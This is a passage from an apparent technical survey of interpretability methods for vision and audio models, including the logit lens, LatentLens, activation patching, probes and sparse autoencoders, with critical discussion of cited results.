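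In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the Diffusion Lens to the image encoder of the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. This encoder is a vision transformer, which processes a picture in patches. Images decoded from the residual stream began to resemble the input only around layer 30 of 48. Those decoded from individual attention heads mostly looked alike and had little to do with the input, perhaps because one head's output is unlike the complete vectors that the decoder normally receives.

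Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, runs the encoder on random noise and pushes one component's output $x^*$ far towards its value $x$ for the real picture:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

All later heads and MLPs keep their outputs from the noise run, so only the component's direct contribution reaches the decoder. To test the method, the researchers overlaid a flower on photographs and had another model pick out the heads whose images showed a flower. Removing those heads' outputs moved the encoder's final output back towards its output for the original photograph, more than removing random heads' outputs did.

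The new lens still has trouble with early layers. Fixing the later components also hides any effect a head has through them, as it does in direct logit attribution. Because the method multiplies the difference by 100, the image shows what a head contributes but not how much. Takatsuki and colleagues, who used only eight photographs, warn that the steering may alter the content and that the decoder can add artefacts.

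A strong decoder can also fill in detail that the state doesn't contain. If the state represents only "large animal", the decoder still has to produce a particular species, pose and background. Toker and colleagues generated four images from the same state with different starting noise, which gives a partial check. A detail that changes between images probably came from the decoder, but one that stays the same may be the decoder's default, such as grey for an elephant.

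In principle, the approach extends to models that produce sound or predict video, if the decoder accepts vectors from earlier layers. The same risk would apply, because a clear voice or a smooth video could come mostly from the decoder rather than from the vector it decodes.

A generator can also help a person name an SAE feature. *D-Scope* (2026) adds one feature's direction only to the patches that cover a chosen object, so a viewer can compare the altered object with the original.

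### Patching and ablation

Interventions measure what a vector does without translating it into anything. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is", and we measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The difference is 4. With "Italy" in the prompt, it is −2. To patch an attention head, a researcher copies its output from the France run into the Italy run. The recovered effect is

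$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{Italy}}{\text{France} - \text{Italy}}$$

A patched difference of 1 would give $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 50\%$. Ablation instead replaces the head's output in the France run with zeros or an average and measures how far the difference falls.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose heads A, B and C each output 1 for France and 0 for Italy, and the later layers compute the difference as $4\max(a, b) + 2c - 2$:

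| Head | Italy run after patching | Effect recovered | France run after ablation | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 67% | 4 | 0% |
| B | 2 | 67% | 4 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 2 | 33% |

A and B carry the same information, and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either one alone makes it look useless, but ablating both lowers the difference to 0. The recovered effects add up to 167%, so they can't be treated as shares of a total.

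The experiment shows that the heads affect the answer, but it doesn't show what their outputs mean. The outputs might represent the country, its language or just the word "France". A second pair of prompts, about the countries where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are, would help rule out the last possibility.

Patching can also test a name that another method has supplied. Barez and colleagues describe patching only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction. For an SAE feature, the researcher changes its strength from $z$ to $z'$ and adds only the resulting difference to the activation:

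$$h' = h + W_{\mathrm{out}}(z' - z)$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

Patching a single direction can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and is (1, 0) for France and (0, 0) for Italy. Later layers ignore the first number but respond to the second. Patching from the France run into the Italy run along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the Italy activation to (0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer zero, so the output changes, although the model never used this activation to tell the countries apart. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and correctly show no effect.

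Patching doesn't depend on words, but sounds and movements are harder to compare than sentences. The France and Italy prompts differ by one word and line up position by position if each country is a single token, whereas two recordings may differ in length and timing. If a robot turns left instead of right, its camera shows a different scene from then on, so later activations differ for many reasons.

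## Image patches inside language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Most of these models use a small network called a connector to join a vision encoder to a language model. The language model therefore receives a picture as vectors that don't come from its vocabulary. Even so, researchers have read these vectors as words, first with the logit lens and later by comparing them with text that the model has processed.

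### From patches to visual tokens

LLaVA 1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, crops a picture to a square and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP computes one vector $v_i$ for each patch. Every patch can attend to every other, so the vector for a patch of fur can already reflect the fact that the fur belongs to a cat. The connector turns each vector into a visual token, $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, with as many numbers as a word embedding. The language model then receives

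$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_{576},\; e_1, \dots, e_m\,]$$

where $e_1$ to $e_m$ are the word embeddings of the question.

The connector can be as simple as a single matrix. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine connectors and left the encoders and language models unchanged. Training rewarded predicting the right words in a caption for the whole picture, with no reward for making a visual token resemble a word's embedding. The language model's layers can process any vector of the right size, so the connector can produce vectors far from every row of $W_E$. Many patches also have no obvious word, such as one showing half a wheel and some road. Visual tokens were also much longer than text vectors, often by a factor of ten to a hundred.

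In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out that the picture comes before the question and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The vectors at patch positions therefore contain nothing about the question.

### Object names in the late layers

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that applying the logit lens to image patches in late layers of LLaVA 1.5 often gave the name of whatever the patch showed. On a patterned sweater, the readouts included "swe", "diam" (presumably for "diamond") and "cross". There was no strong reason to expect the method to work on patches, because the model never has to predict a word at those positions.

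In 170 pictures with a large object, only 23.7% of the object's patches had its name as the top token, even at the best layer for each picture. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, was 6.5%.

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on these patches. They replaced the visual tokens for an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 on average, with an average visual token. LLaVA then failed on 87% of the questions about the object that it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect, and replacing the 40 that integrated gradients ranked highest caused failures on 50%. Information about an object is therefore mostly in the patches that show it. But the experiment changed the language model's input, so it doesn't show that the model uses what the lens reads in late layers. In one picture of apples, numbers that might have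 been a count appeared in the readouts of background patches. Removing those visual tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the same readouts to catch objects that a model mentions but the picture doesn't contain. They scored each object $o$ by its highest probability at any patch $i$ and layer $\ell$:

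$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_{\ell,i}\big)_o$$

Objects in the picture tended to score higher than invented ones. When the score was used to tell the two apart, its mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 22% higher than that of the model's output probability in LLaVA and 47% higher in another model, InstructBLIP. If an object's name has several tokens, the method uses the highest probability among them, so a photograph of a dog could raise the score of "hot dog".

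Jiang and colleagues then edited the patch vectors to remove objects from captions. For each object, they ran its name through the language model, took the vector $t$ at the last token, and subtracted a multiple of each patch vector's component along $t$ wherever that component was positive. In LLaVA, this removed 86% of invented objects from captions but only 7% of real ones. When they used the lens score to choose which objects to remove, the number of invented objects in 500 captions fell from 583 to 444.

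This is causal evidence about patch vectors, but it only partly supports the logit lens. The vector $t$ came from a middle layer rather than from $W_U$. Subtracting the component along $t$ once, as amnesic probing does, would have erased it, but the edit in LLaVA subtracted 3.5 times the component, which turns a value of 2 into −5. That pushes the model away from the word, whether or not the original component had caused the model to produce it.

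### What single words miss

In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that describes a woman's hair as green when only her jacket is. The logit lens misses the error because it detects "green" somewhere in the picture. They argue that the rows of $W_U$ carry no context, so "green" is the same vector for hair and for a jacket, and that rows for separate tokens combine poorly into longer concepts.

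Their alternative, ContextualLens, averages the model's own middle-layer vectors for the words of its answer and finds the patch with the highest cosine similarity. These are the mean average precisions for detecting wrong answers by Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Question about | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
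| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens was close to random on the first three rows. ContextualLens did better on all three, but the model's own output probability was better at detecting errors in counts. For one photograph, ContextualLens scored a wrong count slightly above the right one, presumably because no patch showing a person looks like "three". Its answer vectors also come from positions that have already attended to the picture, so a high similarity may mean that the answer position copied something from the patch. This is useful for detecting errors but is not an independent reading of the patch.

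Part of the logit lens's weakness comes from how people use its readouts. Veikherman and colleagues used the same projection, but only on patches inside a marked box around the object, and measured how the correct colour ranked against other colours. If "yellow" ranks 4,000th and eight of ten other colours rank lower, the score is 0.8, even though "yellow" would not appear in a top-ten list. A small classifier that combined these scores across layers recognised the correct colour on LLaVA-1.6 with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the highest-probability method of Jiang and colleagues. So the colour of a particular object is often recoverable through $W_U$, but only by someone who knows which patches to examine and which words to compare.

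The maps that the logit lens produces are also blurry, especially in newer models. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) attributes this to visual information spreading from patches to text positions. That can't be the whole explanation, because attention copies information without deleting the original, and patches can't take in information from text that comes after them. A more convincing explanation, which the paper also gives, is that ordinary training doesn't penalize the output at patch positions, so nothing keeps those vectors tied to what their patches show.

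They therefore add such a penalty. If $P'$ is the set of patches inside a box around a cat and $v$ is the token "cat", the extra loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

where $P$ contains all the patches and $h_s$ is the final-layer vector at patch $s$. The first term raises "cat" inside the box and the second lowers it elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the overlap between the maps and the marked objects rose from 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71.2% on one benchmark. Accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, while scores on general visual questions rose by at most 0.3 points.

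A sharper map from this method is weak evidence about how the model answers questions. No later layer uses the final-layer vectors at patch positions, so the model could produce a perfect map there without using it to answer. The better answers suggest that training changed earlier layers too, but the boxes also gave the model information that ordinary fine-tuning did not.

Getting meaningful words from image patches may not always require retraining. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that late-layer readouts for patches were mostly punctuation and words like "a" and "in". Removing a component shared with ordinary text changed the readouts for the same patches to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

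### LatentLens

If a late-layer readout of a visual token gives "bench", the token may already have meant "bench" when it entered the language model, or the model's layers may have added that meaning. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises this objection to using $W_U$ and compares visual tokens with the input embeddings in $W_E$ instead. LatentLens, by Krojer and colleagues, compares them with vectors that the language model computes while processing whole phrases, rather than with either matrix.

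They ran 2.99 million captions of image regions through each language model and stored the vectors from eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer. To read a patch vector $h$, the method finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\underset{j,\,t,\,\ell}{\mathrm{arg\,top\text{-}}k}\;\; \frac{h \cdot r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert r_{j,t}^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

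Here $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ of caption $j$ at layer $\ell$, which can differ from the layer $h$ came from. The method returns a word with its caption. For a patch from a church tower, it might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". It can also join the pieces "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry" because it has the original sentence.

Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the readouts. They gave it the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the top five words. GPT-5 counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word was related to it. The researchers compared its judgments with their own labels for 1,020 cases and found 84.4% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

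These are the averages over 15 models and the layers tested:

| Method | What it compares the patch with | Patches judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rows of $W_U$ | 24% |
| Input embeddings | Rows of $W_E$ | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in captions | 68% |

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only 33–35% on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. *LatentLens* nevertheless claims in its abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model and at every layer, which doesn't hold for all 15 models. An earlier version of the paper, which covered ten models, made the same claim.

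A tuned lens improved on the logit lens in only one of four models, raising the score from 7.1% to 8.9%, and lowered the score in the other three. Its training target may be the problem, since the lens learns to match the model's final output at patch positions, where that output has no purpose. In the model where the logit lens worked best, the tuned lens helped in early layers, but its performance collapsed in late ones. The early-layer improvement may explain why *VisLens* (2026) had more success with a tuned lens on early visual tokens. In one example, a model answered that a picture contained no person, while the lens returned "pants", "shorts" and "trousers" for the relevant region. *VisLens* cropped that region and showed it to the model again alongside the whole picture.

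*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) rebuilt LatentLens for four models and compared it with a lens made from attention heads that read text in images. GPT-5 judged the new lens to be as good as LatentLens or better in all four models, so the logit lens can be improved without a bank of captions.

### Why early patches resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a patch with text from any of the eight stored layers. When visual tokens had just entered the language model, their nearest neighbours mostly came from the middle layers, often 8 to 16, rather than the earliest ones. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six of the existing models they tested and in the models they trained.

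A word enters the language model as a fixed embedding and needs several layers to take in its context, whereas an image patch has already taken in the rest of the picture in the vision encoder. In the models with frozen weights, visual tokens also changed little at first. Their cosine similarity to their starting point often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

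Comparing visual tokens with input embeddings should therefore often fail. Suppose the embeddings of "clock" and "soup" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that by layer 8 the model has rotated them to point along (5, 12) and (−12, 5). A visual token for a clock enters the model as (1, 3). Its cosine similarity with the layer-8 vector for "clock" is 0.997, but among the input embeddings it is closer to "soup" (0.95) than to "clock" (0.32).

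The failure varies by model. Input embeddings made 34–62% of patches interpretable in models built on OLMo, an open language model, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

### What counts as interpretable

The bank consists of descriptions of everyday photographs, so LatentLens returns a phrase from such a description whatever the vector contains. It might describe a microscope slide as a patterned carpet. Captions alone don't produce high scores, though. The judge accepted only 12% of patches after 100 training steps, when one connector had learned almost nothing, and 71% when that connector's training was finished.

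The judge's rule is loose, because only one of a patch's top five words has to be related to the image, and that word may name a mood, an activity or something elsewhere in the picture. Krojer and colleagues also trained a model only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The judge still accepted 38% of its patches, because of generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Retraining a connector from a different random start barely changed its score but replaced about half of the top five words.

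The same judge scored all three methods, so the judging rule alone can't explain LatentLens's lead, but differences in the candidate words might explain part of it. LatentLens can return only words that people use to describe pictures, and it completes word fragments before the judge sees them. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, including pieces of code such as "classpath". A fairer comparison would restrict the logit lens to words from the captions. The colour results of Veikherman and colleagues suggest that this could help it considerably.

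Interpretable patches don't guarantee good captions. Models that used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without any text, had patches about as interpretable as the other models' but wrote worse captions. They scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for models with encoders trained on captions.

### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether LatentLens's readouts reflect anything that influences the model's behaviour. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable visual tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved strangely and they left the results out.

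The most direct evidence on this question comes from Veikherman and colleagues, who looked at wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of an object. In 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, their probes found evidence for both the object and the correct answer. To allow for mistakes by the probes, they added noise to the object and calculated a lower bound on the share $\mu$ of errors where the evidence was really present:

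$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found})}{P(\text{no evidence found after adding noise})}$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6% and the denominator is about 69%, which gives a bound of 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds assume that the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when it is only noisy. This assumption could fail if a probe's output depends on the type of object, for example if it reports "yellow" for any banana, even one too dark for its colour to show.

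Increasing the attention from text positions to the object's patches corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probes detect information the model can use, although objects that are easy to probe may also be easier for the model to recognize.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses counterfactual interventions to examine the role of visual concepts in a model's reasoning. Such interventions are a more direct test than a readout of whether the model uses a concept.

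Some of the information the model uses is in patches where a reader would not look for it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model about the order of coloured squares and swapped the left and right strips of visual tokens with those from another picture. The answer changed as expected, for example from the red square to the blue one. Patching only the squares' tokens showed that information about their order was also spread across the background. A lens might correctly label one of those background patches "wall" without showing that the patch helps the model tell left from right.

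## Speech and audio models

A recording of speech contains words, which a vocabulary can list. It also contains a voice, a pitch contour and a rhythm, which a vocabulary mostly can't. Some audio models don't even have a vocabulary of words. How much a lens can recover depends on what the model produces:

- *Text.* Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has an encoder that turns sound into vectors and a decoder that writes the transcript. Audio-language models such as Qwen2-Audio pass an encoder's vectors to a full language model, which can also answer questions about the sound. Both kinds of model have an unembedding matrix for words, but the encoder's own layers never feed into it directly.
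- *Vectors only.* HuBERT is an encoder that learns by predicting labels for hidden stretches of speech. The labels come from an earlier round of training and aren't words, so there is no $W_U$ to borrow.
- *Codec tokens.* Models that speak usually have an output matrix, but many or all of its rows belong to codes for slices of sound.

### Six hundred codes a second

A codec turns each short frame of sound into a vector and then into a few discrete codes. It finds the nearest entry in a list called a codebook, subtracts it, and passes what is left to the next codebook. *AURA* (2026) writes this as

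$$c_i = \underset{w \in C_i}{\arg\min}\,\lVert r_i - w \rVert^2, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - c_i$$

where $C_i$ is a codebook and $r_0$ is the frame's vector. Suppose that vector is (6.2, 2.9). The nearest entry in the first codebook is (6, 3), which leaves (0.2, −0.1). The nearest entry in the second is (0.2, 0). The decoder adds the two entries and works from (6.2, 3).

*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs EnCodec, a codec from Meta, at 6,000 bits a second. At that rate, EnCodec splits each second of sound into 75 frames and represents each frame with one code from each of 8 codebooks, which makes 75 × 8 = 600 codes a second. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each code takes 10 bits. A word that lasts half a second becomes 300 codes.

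A lens applied to a model that outputs these codes returns a ranked list of codes, none of which has a name. Many don't have a fixed sound either. In the example, the second code adds a little to the first number, whichever code came from the first codebook.

The codebooks also capture different information. In speech codecs, according to *AURA*, the earlier ones capture mainly content and the later ones finer detail, such as the speaker's characteristics. Some designers encourage this, as in the codec Mimi, whose first codebook is trained to imitate WavLM, a speech encoder similar to HuBERT (*Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, 2026). *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (Sadok, Hauret and Bavu, 2025) suggests that the other, acoustic codes may be hard to interpret because their training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction.

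### Lenses on models that write text

Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, asked three audio-language models to identify a speaker's gender, language or emotion, or the animal making a sound, using 500 recordings for each. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is", and they applied the logit lens to the last word, "is", at every layer. They counted a layer as correct if the right label scored higher than the other labels. "Cow", for example, had to outscore only eight other animals, not the whole vocabulary, so a list of the ten top-scoring words might have included no animals.

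At the final layer, Qwen2-Audio averaged 86% for gender, 90% for language, 64% for emotion and 89% for animals. DeSTA2 scored only 19% for animals, where guessing would give 11%. On recordings that a model got wrong, the right label often scored well at some middle layer and then fell back. Yang and colleagues conclude that later layers degrade the information. But when recordings are sorted by the model's final answer, the final score must be 100% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so any early success on a wrong answer must be followed by a decline.

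An intervention gives their conclusion some independent support. They found the layer where the lens did best on DeSTA2's wrong answers about animals, and added that layer's activation back in five layers later. This raised accuracy by 16.3% in relative terms, more than using randomly chosen layers did. If the starting accuracy was close to DeSTA2's 19% average, the gain was about three percentage points. They also chose the best strength using the same 400 recordings they tested on.

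Yang and colleagues then blocked the final position from attending to the audio. Scores dropped in most cases, even though earlier positions, including the word "gender", could still attend to it. The models seem to retrieve much of the information from the audio only when they are about to answer, so a lens on an earlier word could easily miss it.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2-Audio and Whisper-large-v3 as they transcribed speech. In both decoders, the logit lens gave the eventual token little probability until about layer 20, after which it rose sharply. For the encoders, which have no $W_U$, the researchers passed vectors from intermediate encoder layers straight to the decoder, an idea borrowed from the Diffusion Lens.

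Whisper's early encoder layers mostly produced empty text or punctuation. At layer 26 of 32, a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts. With Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues suspect the model memorised it from a dataset of emotional speech. Without the recordings, a reader could not tell that these sentences came from the decoder and not from the sound.

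In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for four emotions on top of Whisper's encoder and applied it to every layer, without using the decoder. They call this a logit lens, although its only outputs are the four emotion labels.

Probes recovered information from the encoder that the models' answers don't always reflect. Glazer and colleagues predicted a speaker's gender from layer 25 with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when they asked Qwen2-Audio. A probe for four English accents reached 97.0%.

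Their clearest causal result concerns a known fault in Whisper, which sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. They collected 102 recordings that tended to trigger this, and patched in activations from recordings that didn't. Patching the cross-attention at layer 23, through which the decoder reads the encoder's vectors, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 heads, in layer 18, stopped it in 78% of cases.

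Another experiment used 700 synthetic sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Glazer and colleagues then replaced parts of the model's activations with activations from white noise. Doing this in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, which they take as evidence that the encoder itself contains expectations about meaning. However, they seem to have counted a case as restored if disrupting any one component worked, so each case had many chances to count as a success. It would help to know how often the same disruptions introduce errors in words that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

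### Speech that becomes text inside the model

Some models have rows for both words and sound codes in the same output matrix. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examined models trained on sentences that switch partway through between text and discrete speech units. These units typically come from clustering the vectors of an encoder such as HuBERT rather than from a codec, but like codec codes, they have no names.

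In one of these models, the logit lens mostly showed speech units in the first two or three layers, words through most of the network, and speech units again in the last few layers. In a model based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens placed 62% of spoken words in its top ten and a version of LatentLens placed 68%, while a probe found 88%. The count is generous because a word could appear at any layer and at any point while it was spoken, but control words of similar frequency scored much lower. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the readouts included "London".

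The mistakes suggest that the model pieces words together from their sound. "Kingdom" first appeared as "king", and "lime" appeared as "lie" and then "line".

A shared vocabulary isn't enough to produce this effect. When Sternberg and colleagues trained a similar model on both speech and text but never mixed them within a sentence, the logit lens found only 4% of spoken words. The lens found 2% when they mixed the two in a model that hadn't first been trained on text. They did not test whether the models use the hidden transcript.

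Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, did test this in models that take speech as input and write text. Erasing the directions that predict the transcript showed that the models depend on them. One of them, Ultravox, also behaved much like a pipeline in which Whisper writes a transcript and the same language model reads it. When Ultravox and the pipeline both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time.

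In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It receives the user's speech as codec tokens and outputs two streams, text and codec tokens for the matching sound. While a user asked about the "pros and cons" of renewable energy, the model's text output was mostly padding, but the readouts from its middle layers included words the user was about to say. After "their", they included "own" and "pro", and after "and", they included "con" and "cons". These examples are hand-picked, and Chang and colleagues don't report how often such predictions were right.

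The lens can show the user's words only because the model also generates text, so $W_U$ has rows for words. It can score incoming and outgoing audio only as codec tokens. Chang and colleagues scored the first codebook but not the later ones, which hold the finer acoustic detail, so their readouts can show what the user is saying but not how it sounds.

The codec scores were still useful as measurements. Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that the middle layers gave to the user's next code, which was high while the user spoke and dropped afterwards. When the user interrupted the model, the probability took about 0.6 seconds to recover.

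They tested whether this delay mattered by interrupting models with 100 questions that put the key word first, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex named the subject in 40% of its answers, compared with 74% without an interruption. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation during speaking from the average during listening. Adding it at the moment of interruption raised the figure to 72%, although they appear to have chosen its layer and strength using the same questions. The interruption also lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 28%, and steering raised it to 45%. These accuracy scores are harder to interpret because half of the statements were true, so a model that always agreed would have scored about 50%.

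### Tone of voice

If speech models work largely from an internal transcript, they may fail to use what a transcript leaves out. In Billa's tests on emotion in television dialogue, every openly available speech model did worse than a pipeline that gave a language model only the transcript. Ultravox scored 39.8%, and the best pipeline scored 51.8%.

When an audio-language model misses a speaker's tone of voice, the encoder might have lost it, or the language model might have received it and not used it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tried to distinguish these explanations in four models, using recordings of people saying the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions.

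Probes showed that most of the encoders preserved the tone. Peng and Nuchged then used the logit lens to compare the scores of words such as "question" and "statement" just before the model answered. Finally, they measured how much the sound helped the model's answers by comparing them with its answers in two other runs, one given only a transcript and the other given the transcript plus a written description of the tone. If the model detects 20% of questions from the transcript, 90% with the description and 45% from the sound, the sound has recovered (45 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 36% of the possible improvement.

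These are the shares they found:

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

The lens separated the categories well in eight of the eleven cases, with AUCs from 0.81 to 1.00. In seven of those eight, the answers were clearly worse than with the written description. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the models represent the tone but underuse it. Phi-4's low scores on emotion have a different cause, since its encoder had already lost much of the signal.

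The evidence is stronger for emotion than for questions. In Audio Flamingo 3, a probe extracted only 0.23 of a possible 1 bit about whether a recording was a question, with a margin of error of 0.28 bits. In DeSTA2.5, activations separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model's answer was always "statement". A probe on the audio vectors entering its language model was at most 81% accurate on the same task, so the later activations may reflect something besides tone. The written description is also a demanding comparison, because the word "angry" is unambiguous and an actor's voice may not be.

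Peng and Nuchged next tried to change the models' answers. They averaged the activations for each category and added the difference between the averages at the layer where the lens worked best. This moved the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and task. Patching in activations from a recording with the opposite tone had the same effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings that the model recognised rose from 37% to 100%.

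When the edit was strong enough, however, the model also changed its answer for some recordings from the opposite category. The edit biases the model towards one answer and doesn't restore its ability to choose. This is unsurprising because a direction that the logit lens can read as "angry" probably raises the score of "angry" directly. The experiments show that these activations can control the answer, but they don't explain why the unedited model made so little use of them.

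A sparse autoencoder (SAE) narrowed the effect to between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of the total, which accounted for 95% of the attribution to the answer. Changing only these features raised recognition of the target category to at least 99% in 17 of 18 cases. For emotion, some of the leading features correlated with loudness (0.51 to 0.73 in two models). For questions, the correlation with pitch slope was only about 0.3.

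A list of words is a poor description of loudness, pitch and timing, which are quantities that change over the course of speech. If a voice rises from 120 to 210 hertz over the last third of a second, a readout might contain "question" or "rising", but these words would fit a much smaller or slower rise equally well. A speaker's identity is even harder to describe, since most people's voices have no token, and "female" or "British" fits millions of voices.

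### Sparse features in Whisper and HuBERT

SAEs can find features without using words, which are needed only to name the features afterward. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, with 6,144 features per layer and about 50 active at a time.

They named some features by searching for ones that respond to labelled recordings, and found features for laughter, sighs and whispering. They named others after phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, by lining up speech with its transcript. Averaging the spectrograms around the moments when a feature was active helped them identify features for the beginning and end of speech.

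They also automated the process. They joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips, had one model caption the clips, and had another summarise the captions. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But a feature for the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds.

Aparin and colleagues say in their summary that over half of the features stay consistent when training starts from a different random seed. Their own counts for HuBERT are less even:

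| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features also found with another seed | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |

The claim holds for two of these five layers. HuBERT and Whisper shared only 3% of their features even at the last layer, so we can learn little about one model from a list of the other's features.

A well-named feature may also capture only a small part of what the encoder represents about a sound. The researchers had to remove 1,152 features, 19% of the total, to make the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognisable. They cite work on text models in which removing only tens of features erased a concept.

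Steering with the SAE features worked fairly well. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, and may then transcribe words that nobody said. Aparin and colleagues used a classifier to pick the 100 features that best predicted these false detections, so they didn't need to name the features, and then steered against them. The average rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the share of words that Whisper got wrong on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A steering vector built without an SAE reduced false detections to about 22%. Tripling the strength of the SAE steering nearly eliminated them, but also raised the error rate on real speech to 98.4%.

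### Speech and music generators

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CosyVoice3, which generates 25 speech tokens a second from text. They had Google's Gemini name each feature from the text or one-second clips that activated it most, then use the name to pick out new examples. Gemini did this with an AUC of 0.92 for features that respond to text, but only 0.65 for features that respond to sound. Both scores may be too high because Gemini also wrote the names it was testing.

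The sound features could still have large effects. Increasing one raised the estimated probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.02 to 0.79. Another changed the time the voice took to say the same text from 4.0 seconds to between 2.8 and 10.6 seconds. Its label, "speech-rate variation", is accurate but gives neither the speech rate nor whether it rises or falls.

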